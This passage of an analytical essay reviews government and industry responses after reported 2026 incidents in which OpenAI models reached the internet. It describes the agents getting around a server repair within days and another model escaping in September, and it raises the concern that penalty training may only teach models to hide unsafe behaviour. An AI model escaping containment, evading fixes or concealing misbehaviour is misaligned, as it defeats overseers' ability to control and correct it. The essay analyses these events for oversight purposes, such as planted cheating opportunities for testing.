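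American officials mostly sought information at first. On 4 August state attorneys general (2026) demanded OpenAI's records of the July attack and of any earlier intrusions by its models. Members of Congress sent letters, and The Jerusalem Post reported on an investigation by Alabama. Such inquiries can reveal hidden incidents, but none of these required a developer to slow down.

Some of the proposals for stronger action came from the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and that companies and governments should coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Coordinating the pace required other companies and governments to agree.

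On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the country would not be putting on the brakes.

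Soares's prediction therefore held up well for the American federal government in the months after the attack, but less well for the companies, which paused work, cancelled a release and agreed to let outsiders in. However, a few months is a short time to judge a government, since laws often take years. A more serious incident might also produce a stronger reaction, although Covid shows that even a very large disaster does not guarantee one.

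### Faster correction without slower progress

Most of these responses were meant to help people find and fix problems sooner rather than to slow AI down. Faster correction could still make a large difference because, by the earlier formula, N = kd/r, it gives developers more chances to learn. If dangerous but beatable systems are around for a year and each correction takes 55 days, the time OpenAI took to get from the first internet access to containment, developers get between six and seven chances. If each correction takes two weeks, they get 26.

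But containing an incident does not necessarily correct its cause. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, and its agents got around the repair within days. It tightened security again in August, and another model reached the internet in September. Each failure involved a different weakness, so the repairs may have fixed the faults they targeted without changing the models' tendency to look for new ones.

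OpenAI now plans to train its models against this tendency by penalizing unsafe behaviour. As with Agent-4's retraining in *AI 2027*, this might only teach them to hide it, so if no incidents were reported in 2027, that would not by itself show that the models had become safer. Evaluators would need other evidence. For example, they could plant opportunities to cheat that did not appear in training and check whether the models take them.
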